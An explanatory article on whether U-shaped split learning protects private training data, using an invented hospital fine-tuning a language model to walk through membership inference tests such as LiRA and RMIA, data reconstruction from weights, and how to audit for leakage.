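# Recovering private training data from neural networks, and whether keeping the first and last layers private prevents it

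## The three-part split and the ways training data can leak

Split learning is a way to train a neural network on records that their owner does not want to hand over. Two parties divide the network between them. The data holder, say a hospital, runs some of the layers on its own machines, next to the records. An outside party with more computing power, the server, runs the rest. The two exchange long lists of numbers throughout training, and the records stay where they are. In the three-part split, which most researchers call U-shaped split learning, the data holder keeps both ends of the network: the first layers, or head, and the last layers, or tail. The server runs the body in between. (Some authors write bottom, trunk and top.)

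Training records can leak even if their owner never shares them, because the numbers sent out during training and the weights of the finished network both depend on them. How much an outsider can recover from either depends on what the outsider sees and on how networks train.

### How a network comes to hold traces of single records

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and puts out a new list, its activation, which the next layer takes in. The weights are the adjustable part, and a modern language model has billions of them. During training the network produces an output for a record, and a formula, the loss, turns the gap between that output and the correct answer (the label) into a single number. The gradient says how much the loss would change if a given weight moved slightly. Training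 then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L the loss and η the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

Backpropagation computes gradients from the last layer back to the first. To compute the gradients for its own weights, a layer needs only the activation it received in the forward pass and the gradient for its output from its neighbours. Different parties can therefore hold the two sides of a cut, which is a point between two layers where the network is split.

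NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines fine-tuning as adapting a pre-trained model to a specific task or domain. The procedure is the same as training from scratch, except that it starts from weights that already work instead of random ones. These starting weights are often public.

Training does not separate what is general in a record from what is particular to it. When thousands of letters share a turn of phrase, their gradients push the weights the same way. An unusual letter gets no such reinforcement, and lowering the loss on it may mean storing something about that one letter. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measured this in image classifiers by estimating how much more likely a network was to classify a training image correctly when that image was in the training set than when it was left out. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two standard image collections,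 a significant fraction of the images scored high. Those images were a mixture of unusual examples and outliers or mislabelled ones. The finding fits a theory that networks must memorise unusual examples to be accurate on rare groups. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation in machine learning, adds that during training a worthless or mislabelled record looks statistically the same as a useful record from a rare group. If clinical text behaves like images here, the network is most likely to memorise the records of patients with rare diseases.

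Language models can also retain details that they are never trained to output. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) worked with 26,306 German discharge summaries from a Munich university hospital and fine-tuned models to write the follow-up plan. Personal names appeared in the input but never in the target output, yet fine-tuning still raised the probability that the model gave to the true names. Repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in which names came out, so the number of times a name occurs is a poor guide to which patients are exposed.

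A large model guesses some names correctly whether or not it trained on them, and a tester who doesn't also run the model as it was before fine-tuning will mistake those guesses for leaks. In their results, Llama 3.1 8B, given the text just before a name, completed 13 names correctly before fine-tuning and only 8 after it. A looser count, which accepts any name found anywhere in the dataset, rose from 1,781 to 5,469, but the number of different names fell from 1,002 to 310.

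### One training step at an invented hospital

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that drafts discharge letters. It has 20,000 old letters and picks a language model whose weights are free to download. The model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It has 32 blocks, which are groups of layers with the same shape, arranged one after another. The hospital cannot train a model of this size on its own, so it hires a cloud company.

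The hospital keeps the table that turns tokens into numbers, blocks 1 and 2, blocks 31 and 32, and the final layer, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token. The company runs blocks 3 to 30. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) calls an arrangement with one data holder "single-client split learning" and gives a hospital as a typical user.

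Call the letter x and the correct next tokens y. One training step on that letter takes four messages.

1. Activations up. The hospital runs the letter through the head and sends the result, h = head(x), to the company.
2. Activations down. The company runs h through its 28 blocks and sends back z = body(h).
3. Gradients up. The hospital runs z through the tail, compares the prediction with y and computes the loss. It updates the tail and sends the company ∂L/∂z, the gradient for the activations it has just received.
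4. Gradients down. The company uses ∂L/∂z to update the body, works its way back to the first cut and sends the hospital ∂L/∂h. The hospital updates the head.

Both parties see all four messages. The hospital also has the letter, the correct answers, the loss, and the weights of the head and tail, but it never sees the weights of the body. The company has the weights of the body at every step, but it never sees the letter, the prediction, the loss, or the current weights of the head and tail. It does know their exact starting weights, because the model was free to download.

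The activations that cross a cut, which researchers often call "smashed data", take up far more space than the original text. Suppose each token is sent as 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, a common width for a model with 32 blocks. A letter of 1,000 tokens, which takes a few kilobytes as text, then becomes about 8 megabytes in each message and 33 megabytes over the four messages. One pass through all 20,000 letters sends about 650 gigabytes. The messages are large enough to hold the full text of each letter, but their size doesn't prove that anyone can recover it.

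Traffic is also a practical drawback of the three-part split. In a two-part split, the server runs everything after the head, and the two sides exchange only one pair of messages per step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that the three-part version doubles the traffic, and that moving the cut to another block of a language model does not shrink the messages, because every block outputs lists of the same length.

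### Origins, and the reasons for using it

Gupta and Raskar (2018) introduced the method in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, using the example of Alice, who has data, and Bob, who has a supercomputer. In their basic version, Alice sends Bob the labels along with the activations. They also described a variant in which the network wraps around, so that Alice runs the last layers too and keeps the labels. Later that year, *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018), which Gupta and Raskar co-wrote, named this the U-shaped configuration and recommended it where labels are themselves sensitive, such as a patient's disease status.

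Splitting does not change what the network learns. Each party carries out its share of the same arithmetic in the same order, so the result should match ordinary training, and Gupta and Raskar confirmed this in tests. On CIFAR-10, another image collection, a network reached 92.45% accuracy on a single machine and 92.43% with their method. The hospital therefore gives up no accuracy, but its finished model has also memorised just what an ordinarily trained one would have.

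People usually give three reasons for using the method, and each applies differently to a fine-tuned language model. The best-documented reason is that clients do less computation. When 100 clients trained an image network, Vepakomma and colleagues reported that each needed 0.1548 teraflops with this method, about 190 times less than the 29.4 needed with federated learning, in which every client trains the whole network and shares only its updates. But the early layers of an image network are small, whereas the blocks of a language model are all the same size, so a hospital that keeps four of 32 blocks still does about an eighth of the work.

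Providers have their own reason to split the model, since a client can then train with it without receiving all of it. One of Gupta and Raskar's requirements was that Bob, the provider, control the network's design and keep part of the weights needed to run it. In the hospital example, the starting weights are public, so the company has little to hide at first. By the end of training, it holds 28 blocks that have been changed by training on the hospital's letters. Unless the contract says otherwise, the hospital cannot run its assistant without the company.

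The remaining reason is that the records stay with whoever holds them, which helps with privacy law and with reluctant partners. Some papers also claim a lower risk of inversion, which means working back from shared numbers to the data. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023) compared the method with federated learning on five health datasets and lists this lower risk among the advantages in its conclusion, along with similar accuracy.

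The original argument for privacy was weak because it assumed that Bob would have to search for the arrangement of Alice's layer. Gupta and Raskar reasoned that a fully connected layer with N outputs has at least N! equivalent arrangements, since the outputs can come in any order. With 4,096 outputs and one test per second, Bob would need longer than the age of the universe to find Alice's. The count is right, but Bob can instead train a second network to turn activations back into inputs. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, did this with a server that knew neither the design nor the weights of the head, and concluded that splitting a network offers little beyond "security through obscurity". Gupta and Raskar had granted that Bob could build a decoder if Alice revealed the current weights of her layers. Their Alice began with random weights, but the hospital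 begins with weights that the company can download, so on the first day of training the company has the current weights and can build that decoder.

### What can leak

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, or a good guess at it, tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Membership alone can reveal private information. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone took part reveals their diagnosis.

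In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and infers the rest, such as a patient's HIV status from their name, age and visit date. Property inference, a related attack, reveals facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with HIV, without identifying individuals.

In reconstruction, the attacker recovers a private record they did not have, or a close likeness of it. NIST distinguishes this from model inversion, which builds a typical member of a class. For example, inversion might produce a blurred average of all the chest scans labelled "pneumonia" rather than any one patient's scan. Verbatim extraction is a narrower kind of reconstruction, in which the attacker gets a generative model to output training text or images that it has memorised.

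Sources use these terms differently, so an auditor reading a supplier's claims should check which meaning applies. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, reserves "data reconstruction" for attacks that use a model's internal numbers and "data extraction" for those that read memorised examples from its output. It treats attribute inference as a separate attack, whereas NIST classes it as reconstruction.

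Tests for attribute inference and verbatim extraction need care because a model can answer correctly without having memorized the answer. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a language model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-practice patients, then prompted it as an outsider might. Prompts with public facts such as age, sex and occupation recovered sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When the prompts also included the details found on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, last visit, provider and practice), 95.9% of the generated notes contained text copied from the patient's own records.

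Even so, 36% of the copied tokens were template wording such as section headings. For diagnoses, the researchers compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it, to separate memorization from plausible guessing. They scored the results by AUROC, the chance that the test ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than random. The AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. The researchers chose patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, so the results lean towards the worst case.

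Label inference recovers the private correct answers. For a network that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", this reveals the diagnosis but not the scan. For a language model trained on letters, the correct answer at each position is the next token of the letter, so recovering the labels recovers the text, as Liu and colleagues stress. Keeping the tail at the hospital therefore matters more for letters than for scans, but it does not rule out label inference, because the gradients the hospital sends up still depend on the labels.

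Model stealing means building a copy of a model, or recovering its weights, from its answers. It takes the owner's property but doesn't directly reveal any record. It still belongs on an auditor's list because NIST says it is often a step towards other attacks. An attacker with a good copy can examine its internals at leisure. In the hospital's case, the company lacks the head and the tail, and a reasonably good copy of both would complete its model.

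### Who is in a position to look

A user of the finished model may only be able to type prompts and read answers. At the hospital, this user could be a clinician at a partner clinic or a patient using a help page. The split makes no difference to them because the prompt passes through the head, body and tail just as it would in an undivided model. The attacks by Ronaghi and colleagues needed only this kind of access.

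A server taking part in training sees far more, and what it can do depends on whether it follows the protocol. An honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, server follows the protocol and analyses everything it receives. The hospital sees nothing wrong, because the model trains as it should. A malicious server also departs from the protocol. It can steer the head through the gradients it sends back, because these determine how the head's weights change. In the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the server drops the agreed task and sends gradients that train the head to imitate a network of the server's own, whose outputs it has already learned to turn back into inputs. This requires auxiliary data of the same kind as the private records, which for the hospital might be discharge letters from elsewhere. The server can still steer the head when the hospital keeps the tail, because the server still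 sends the last message of every training step. The basic protocol does not include a check on that message. Shabbir and colleagues list the lack of robust ways to verify the training process among split learning's limitations.

Another possible observer is whoever holds the body after training ends: the company, a firm that buys it, or a thief. This observer may have none of the messages, but it has the final weights of 28 blocks and can compare them number by number with the public starting weights to see how training on the letters changed them. It can also try attaching the public head and tail to the fine-tuned body. How well they work with it depends on how much the hospital's own head and tail changed during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues report attacks that rely on those changes being small.

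One company can hold all of these positions. It runs the body during training, keeps a copy, and may have a user account on the finished assistant.

The assistant also handles information that was never in the training set. When a doctor types notes about a new patient, the head turns them into activations, the company runs the body on them, and the tail produces the draft. Activations still travel to the company's server and back, as in training, but gradients do not. The new patient is not among the 20,000 letters, so there is no membership for an attacker to infer, but the server can still try to rebuild the notes from the activations. Kiribuchi and colleagues list leakage of inputs separately from leakage of training data, and the two need different protections. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what an observer sees, does not protect later prompts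 if the hospital applies it only during training. If the hospital later fine-tunes the assistant on what its doctors typed, those prompts become training records.

| Observer | Weights it has | What it sees of the training letters | What it sees of later prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who can only query the finished model | None | Whatever the model's answers give away | Its own prompts and the answers to them |
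| Honest-but-curious server | The body at every step; the public starting weights of the head and tail | All four messages for every letter | Activations up and down, if it still runs the body |
| Malicious server | The same | All four messages, from a head that its false gradients have shaped | The same activations, from whatever head its gradients left behind |
| Holder of the body after training | The final body; the public starting weights of the whole model | No messages, only the changes the letters made to the body | Nothing, unless it also runs the body for the hospital |

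## Testing whether a record was in the training data

In a query-only membership test, the tester submits a record and judges from the model's output whether the model trained on it. This requires no access to any layer, so keeping the first and last layers private doesn't prevent it. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) note in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that attacks using a model's internals do only marginally better than attacks using its outputs, because a record's final loss is the best single predictor of membership.

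### Why training records have lower loss

Every training step lowers the loss on the records used in that step. Only part of this improvement carries over to new records, so after training the average loss is usually lower on training records than on new ones from the same source. A model overfits when this gap is large.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines this test as a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether the tester receives a record from the training set (a member) or from the general population, and the tester guesses which. The true positive rate is the share of members that the tester flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the tester flags by mistake. The tester's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for perfect knowledge. Differential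 privacy sets an upper limit on this advantage.

Overfitting is provably enough to make membership inference possible, but it isn't necessary. Someone can tamper with the training procedure so that the model hardly overfits, yet its answers still reveal exactly which records were in the training data to anyone who knows how the procedure was altered. A small gap between training loss and test loss is therefore weak evidence of privacy when somebody else wrote the training code.

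### A loss threshold, and why average accuracy misleads

The simplest test labels a record a member of the training data if its loss is below a fixed threshold. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on an image classifier that was 92% accurate on new images. The test was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But only 48% of the images in the lowest 1% by loss were members, while all of those in the highest 1% were non-members. The test can rule out membership but can't confirm it, because any accurate model has low loss on easy records, including ones it wasn't trained on. For example, a discharge letter after routine cataract surgery is mostly template, so it would look like a training record even if it wasn't one.

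An attack's average accuracy doesn't show whether it exposes a few people with certainty. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Among 20,000 patients, the first attack would expose 20, while the attacker would learn almost nothing about anyone from the second.

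For this reason, researchers now fix a low false positive rate, often 0.1%, and report the true positive rate at that setting. This is the share of members the test finds while wrongly flagging no more than one non-member in 1,000. The loss threshold found no members at that setting. AUROC, the ranking score, has the same weakness as accuracy because it averages in error rates far too high to be useful to an attacker.

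### Reference models and the likelihood ratio

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) proposed that an attacker collect data similar to the target model's training data and use it to train several "shadow models", now more often called reference models, that imitate the target. Since the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, the models' outputs can be used to train a classifier to tell members (records in the training data) from non-members. The method worked on commercial services whose inner workings the researchers didn't know. On models trained on 10,000 shopping records, median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. On Texas hospital discharge records it was over 70%.

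That classifier still made no allowance for how easy each individual record is. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, does. For each record x, some reference models train with x and some without it. The attacker fits a bell curve to the scores that each group gives to x, and then checks which curve better explains the score s from the target model:

Λ(x) = p(s | μ_in, σ_in²) / p(s | μ_out, σ_out²)

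Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group's scores, and p is the height of the bell curve at s. For a classifier, s is log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability the model gives the correct class, because those values roughly follow a bell curve. For a language model, s can be the loss. The attacker can use the same reference models for every record by training each model on a random half of the dataset, so that each record is in the training data of about half the models.

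In this example, which uses invented figures, the auditor tests whether the hospital's model was trained on a letter about a patient with a rare metabolic disease. The auditor trains 128 reference models, 64 with the letter and 64 without. Loss per token on the letter averages 1.80 in the first group and 2.10 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both. The hospital's own model has a loss of 1.85. At that value, the "in" curve has a height of 3.52 and the "out" curve 0.175, so Λ is about 20. This means the observed loss is about 20 times as likely if the letter was in the training data as if it was not.

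If the averages for the cataract letter are 1.18 and 1.20 with the same spread, and the hospital's model has a loss of 1.20 on it, then Λ is 0.98, which is no evidence either way. A plain loss threshold would have flagged the cataract letter first.

Carlini and colleagues compared the three tests on two image collections and on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia sentences, using 256 reference models:

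| Test | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% | not tested |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10 the accuracies differ by about four points, but LiRA finds 28 times as many members as the older shadow-model test.

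LiRA's drawback is that it takes a lot of computation. An "offline" version trains only models without the record and works out how often such a model would score this well on it by chance (about 0.6% of the time for the rare-disease letter). Carlini and colleagues found this version only slightly weaker, but later tests found a larger gap. On CIFAR-10, Jebreel and Sánchez found that it identified 3.3% of members, compared with 10.3% for the full version.

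RMIA, which Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) introduced in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, gets more out of fewer models by also comparing the record with other records. The attacker first divides the probability that the target model gives to x by the average that the reference models give it:

α(x) = p_target(x) / mean p_reference(x)

The attacker then computes the same ratio, α(z), for many records z from the general population. The score for x is the share of these records for which α(x)/α(z) is at least γ, a threshold of 1 or slightly more. With γ = 1, a score of 0.98 means that x's ratio is at least as high as those of 98% of the comparison records. With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA reached an AUROC of 0.69 and offline LiRA reached 0.53. With 254 models, RMIA and full LiRA both reached 0.72.

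RMIA did less well on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found RMIA ahead with four reference models (0.643 to 0.594) but LiRA ahead with 64 (0.678 to 0.658). RMIA also needs at least 1,000 comparison records to work at a false positive rate of 0.1%, because its score can't take more distinct values than there are comparison records. An auditor should use LiRA if they can train dozens of reference models, and RMIA if they can train only a handful.

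### When the model gives only an answer

Even if the model's owner hides the probabilities and returns only the predicted label, a tester can still flag every correctly classified record as a training record. When half the tested records come from the training data, the accuracy of this crude test is ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2, which is 54% for a model that is 99% accurate on training records and 91% accurate on new ones.

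Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, did better by altering the input until the label changed. Training records usually withstand more alteration, so the amount needed can be used in place of the hidden probability. Their tests performed as well as those that use probabilities, and defeated defences that blur the probabilities. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, found the same pattern. They also ran a test using a copy of the model built from its labels.

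These early tests were slow and often wrong. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best of them needed about 6,000 queries per image, and that at most 71.4% of the CIFAR-10 images it flagged were in the training data. The test introduced in *OSLO* needs one query. The attacker uses models they trained themselves to alter the image just enough that a model that never trained on it should misclassify it. If the target model still classifies it correctly, the attacker flags the image. On CIFAR-10, 96.2% of the flagged images were in the training data, though the attacker needs auxiliary data to train their models.

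For a language model, the equivalent of a bare label is text without token probabilities. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes tests that estimate the missing probabilities from how close the generated text is in meaning to the real continuation. Older text-only methods did badly, scoring between 0.50 and 0.55 in most of the comparisons in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025). Hiding token probabilities probably hinders an outside user of the hospital's assistant, but the hospital's own audit should use them because a later interface or a better attack might expose the same information.

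### What a positive result means

A flag on a record means little until one knows how many of the tested records were members to begin with. If π is that share, the chance that a flagged record really is a member is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With LiRA's CIFAR-10 result, 8.4% of members found at 0.1% false positives, testing 10,000 records gives:

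| Members among the 10,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged record is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 420 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 84 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 (1%) | 8 | 10 | 46% |

The rare-disease letter works the same way. A ratio of 20 multiplies the odds of membership by 20. The probability of membership is then 95% if half of the candidates were members, but 17% if 1% were.

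Published evaluations mostly assume that half the records tested were in the training data ("members"). Jebreel and Sánchez argue that 10% or less is more realistic. They also argue that an outside attacker has to set the test's threshold on reference models, and that this threshold transfers imperfectly to the target. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with standard measures against overfitting, they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. With 1% members, about two-thirds of the flagged images were members. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, offer an add-on for existing tests that limits the expected share of flagged records that are not members.

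For a hospital, the chance that a candidate's records were in the training data can be low or high, depending on what the attacker already knows. It is well below 1% for an attacker who picks names from the phone book, but much higher for an insurer who knows that someone was an inpatient there in the right years. If the hospital has announced that it trained on every letter from those years, the insurer can conclude without a test that the person's letters were included.

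### The evidence on language models

Hayes and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind. They trained over 4,000 models of the GPT-2 design, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters (weights), on web text and attacked them using LiRA with 128 reference models. With a single pass over the training data, as is typical, AUROC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.592 for the 10-million-parameter model, 0.699 for 85 million, 0.689 for 302 million, 0.547 for 489 million and 0.553 for 1 billion. Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members and 287 were not.

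*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that weaker tests often did little better than guessing on language models. The LiRA results indicate that this was partly because of the tests themselves, and partly because a single pass over a vast dataset leaves little detectable evidence of most records.

Records are easier to detect when a model trains on them repeatedly. When Hayes and colleagues trained the 140-million-parameter model for ten passes over the same data, AUROC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Larger models also leaked more when the dataset was held fixed. Both findings are a concern for fine-tuning, where a large model typically goes over a small private dataset several times. After a single pass, however, leakage peaked at around a million examples and was lower for both much smaller and much larger datasets,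 so a small dataset alone did not lead to high leakage.

Research on classifiers also points to higher risk for small datasets. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) derives a rule for a simplified fine-tuned classifier in which the excess of true over false positives is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per class, so four times as many examples halve it. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise heavily.

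Fine-tuning looks safer than training from scratch on the same records. On CIFAR-10, Jebreel and Sánchez correctly identified 10.3% of an ordinary model's training records, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. At the same false positive rate, they identified 2.7% after adding measures against overfitting, and 0.5% when they also started from a pre-trained network, which had a different design. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class, the pre-trained start helped much less, lowering the share from 3.1% to 2.4%.

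None of these experiments matches the hospital's case, in which a model of roughly seven billion parameters is trained on 20,000 letters several times over. The hospital therefore can't use their figures and has to measure its own.

Such measurements are rare mainly because they require so much computation. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) still treats LiRA as the standard for high-precision tests, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) identifies retraining as the main obstacle to routine audits. Some newer methods avoid retraining. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) describes one that replaces the reference models by using the target model alone to estimate statistically how its weights might otherwise have turned out.

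### Members and non-members that differ in other ways

Some earlier papers reported much better results on large language models, with an AUROC of around 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues explain why those figures are unreliable. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so researchers used text from before its training cutoff as members and text from after it as non-members. The two groups then differ in date as well as membership, so a test can score well by picking up new names and events. In controlled comparisons, many of the same tests barely beat guessing.

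A hospital could easily make the same mistake. If it trains on letters from 2019 to 2024 and uses letters from 2025 as non-members, a new drug or a redesigned template will distinguish the two groups. Comparing cardiology letters with oncology letters fails for the same reason.

The remedy is to choose at random, before training starts, which patients' letters go into the training set. The choice is made by patient rather than by letter because two letters about the same person share so much text that training on one lowers the loss on the other. A quick check is to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the letters alone, without querying the model. If the classifier does better than chance, the split is flawed.

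### Running the audit

Before training, the hospital's auditor sets aside a random group of patients whose letters the model will never train on. The group has to be large because with only 2,000 held-out letters, a false positive rate of 0.1% is two letters, and one more or fewer noticeably changes the result.

An auditor can also plant records, often called canaries, in the training data. The auditor might write 1,000 versions of a fictional letter that differ only in a random detail, such as an invented patient number, and pick one at random to include. A model that had not learned from the planted version would give it the lowest loss only one time in 1,000. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) identifies only three cases in which a tester can establish the false positive rate without retraining, and random canaries are one of them.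 Canaries show whether the training procedure can store a detail of that kind, but not which real patients are exposed.

For that, the auditor needs reference models, fine-tuned from the same public starting weights with the same settings, each on a random half of the letters. Hayes and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding models. Going from one to eight raised AUROC by 13.3%, from eight to 64 by another 7.6%, and from 128 to 256 by 0.2%. Under the three-part split, a hospital that can't train alone has to run the reference models through the same company. At the traffic worked out earlier, training sixteen of them would send about five terabytes per pass, and an honest-but-curious server would get about eight more training runs' worth of messages on each letter. The hospital could avoid this by renting separate machines that it controls.

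The auditor can also use each reference model in turn as the target, as Jebreel and Sánchez did in their experiments, to get many measurements instead of one. Because the auditor knows which records were in the training data and can set thresholds exactly, the result should be close to the worst privacy leak this kind of test could reveal.

The audit report should give the true positive rate at 0.1% false positives, the number of letters that rate is based on, and a list of the letters whose "in" and "out" scores differ most. A single run is an unreliable way to choose those letters. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the set of records flagged at very low false positive rates changed a great deal from run to run. Rankings by likelihood ratio were steadier, though the very top still shifted. The auditor should therefore repeat the whole procedure, list the letters that repeatedly rank near the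 top, and have someone who knows the patients read them.

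## Testing whether records can be recovered from the finished model

A membership test starts from a known record, whereas a recovery attack must produce one from the model and perhaps some auxiliary data. Some recovery attacks need only the model's outputs, but others need its weights, and the company that ran the middle layers has only some of those.

### Searching for an input the model scores highly

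Model inversion, which Fredrikson and others demonstrated on face recognition in 2015, works backwards from a class. The attacker chooses a class y, starts with an arbitrary input x, and repeatedly adjusts x to lower the model's loss for that class:

min over x of L(f(x), y)

Here f is the trained model. The calculation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The attacker needs the weights to compute each change to the input. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* notes that the search settles on the input near its starting point that gives the model's most confident output, so the result depends heavily on where the search starts.

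The search usually produces a typical member of the class, because nothing in the formula refers to a particular record. A classifier of chest scans gives a high "pneumonia" score to any image with the features that set pneumonia apart from the other classes, and the search combines those features whether or not any one patient had them all. In face recognition, however, each class is one person, so a typical member resembles that person.

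Later versions of model inversion produce sharper pictures by using information from outside the model. Some search only among the outputs of an image generator the attacker has trained on auxiliary data. This generator would produce realistic faces regardless of the classifier's training data, so a sharp picture is not evidence of a leak. The hospital's letter-writing assistant has no classes of this kind, so model inversion matters more for a hospital that trains a classifier.

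### Solving for the training data from the weights

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered actual training images from a classifier's weights. Their method relies on a mathematical relation between the final weights and the training data. Take a network Φ with weights θ that sorts inputs into two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Once it classifies every training record correctly, further training keeps increasing its confidence. For certain networks, earlier theorists had proved that the weights then approach a direction that satisfies

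θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇θ Φ(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Here xᵢ is training record i, and ∇θ Φ(θ; xᵢ) lists how much the output for that record would change if each weight changed slightly. The weights are therefore a sum of contributions from the training records. The coefficient λᵢ is zero except for records on the margin, which the network classifies least confidently.

The attacker knows θ but not the records. They make up a set of candidate records and coefficients, then adjust both to shrink the gap between the two sides:

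‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇θ Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²

Extra terms penalise negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. The relation supplies one equation per weight, and the network that Haim and colleagues attacked had about 4.1 million weights. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so 500 images have about 1.5 million unknowns. Having more equations than unknowns suggests that the weights could hold enough information to recover the images, though it doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

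The researchers recovered recognisable, slightly noisy copies of dozens of training images from networks trained on 500 images. In a simpler test with 20 points on a plane, their method found all 20, while model inversion found seven.

The conditions favoured recovery, though. The researchers trained networks with three fully connected layers for a million passes over the data, starting from unusually small weights. Recovery got harder with more training images and worked only for images on the margin. The researchers also generated 100,000 candidates and picked the best by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker wouldn't have.

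*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes, but *Data Reconstruction* (2026) still describes the method's theoretical foundations as incomplete. In *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that false training sets can satisfy the equation just as well as the true one. For example, an attacker can often replace one record with two, one on either side of it, and the equation will still hold. If the real records don't span every dimension of the input space, the false ones can be arbitrarily far from them.

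The attack therefore depends on prior knowledge, such as the range of pixel values, and recoveries got worse as Refael and colleagues weakened that knowledge. This dependence gives a hospital limited protection, since anyone can find out what a discharge letter looks like. Refael and colleagues also found that networks trained for longer leaked less, but Haim and colleagues got better recoveries after more training, so an auditor shouldn't count on either short or long training as a protection.

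A newer variant suits fine-tuned models because it uses the change in the weights since the start of training, which the company can compute for the body. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* that this method can approximately recover records from a simplified two-layer network if the network is wide enough. They tested it on synthetic data and CIFAR-10. Their most efficient version uses the change in the first layer to narrow the search, then solves for the records from the last layer. Under the three-part split, the company doesn't have the final weights of either layer. It could apply the general formula to the body, but the calculation would also need the head and tail, or good approximations of them.

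None of these experiments tested anything close to a language model. Language models have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, and the original theorem excludes networks with them. Fine-tuning also makes a few passes over the data instead of a million. But the number of equations does not rule out recovery. The hospital's 20,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each contain 20 million unknown tokens, and the model has about seven billion weights, each of which supplies one equation.

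### An attacker who knows every record but one

Balle and others (2022) studied an informed attacker, who has the finished model and every training record except one, and tries to recover the missing one. Similarly, if a hospital publishes the exact average age of 20,000 patients, anyone who knows 19,999 of the ages can calculate the last one. A trained model summarizes its data in a far more complicated way, but an attacker who can account for the influence of all the other records can attribute what remains to the missing one.

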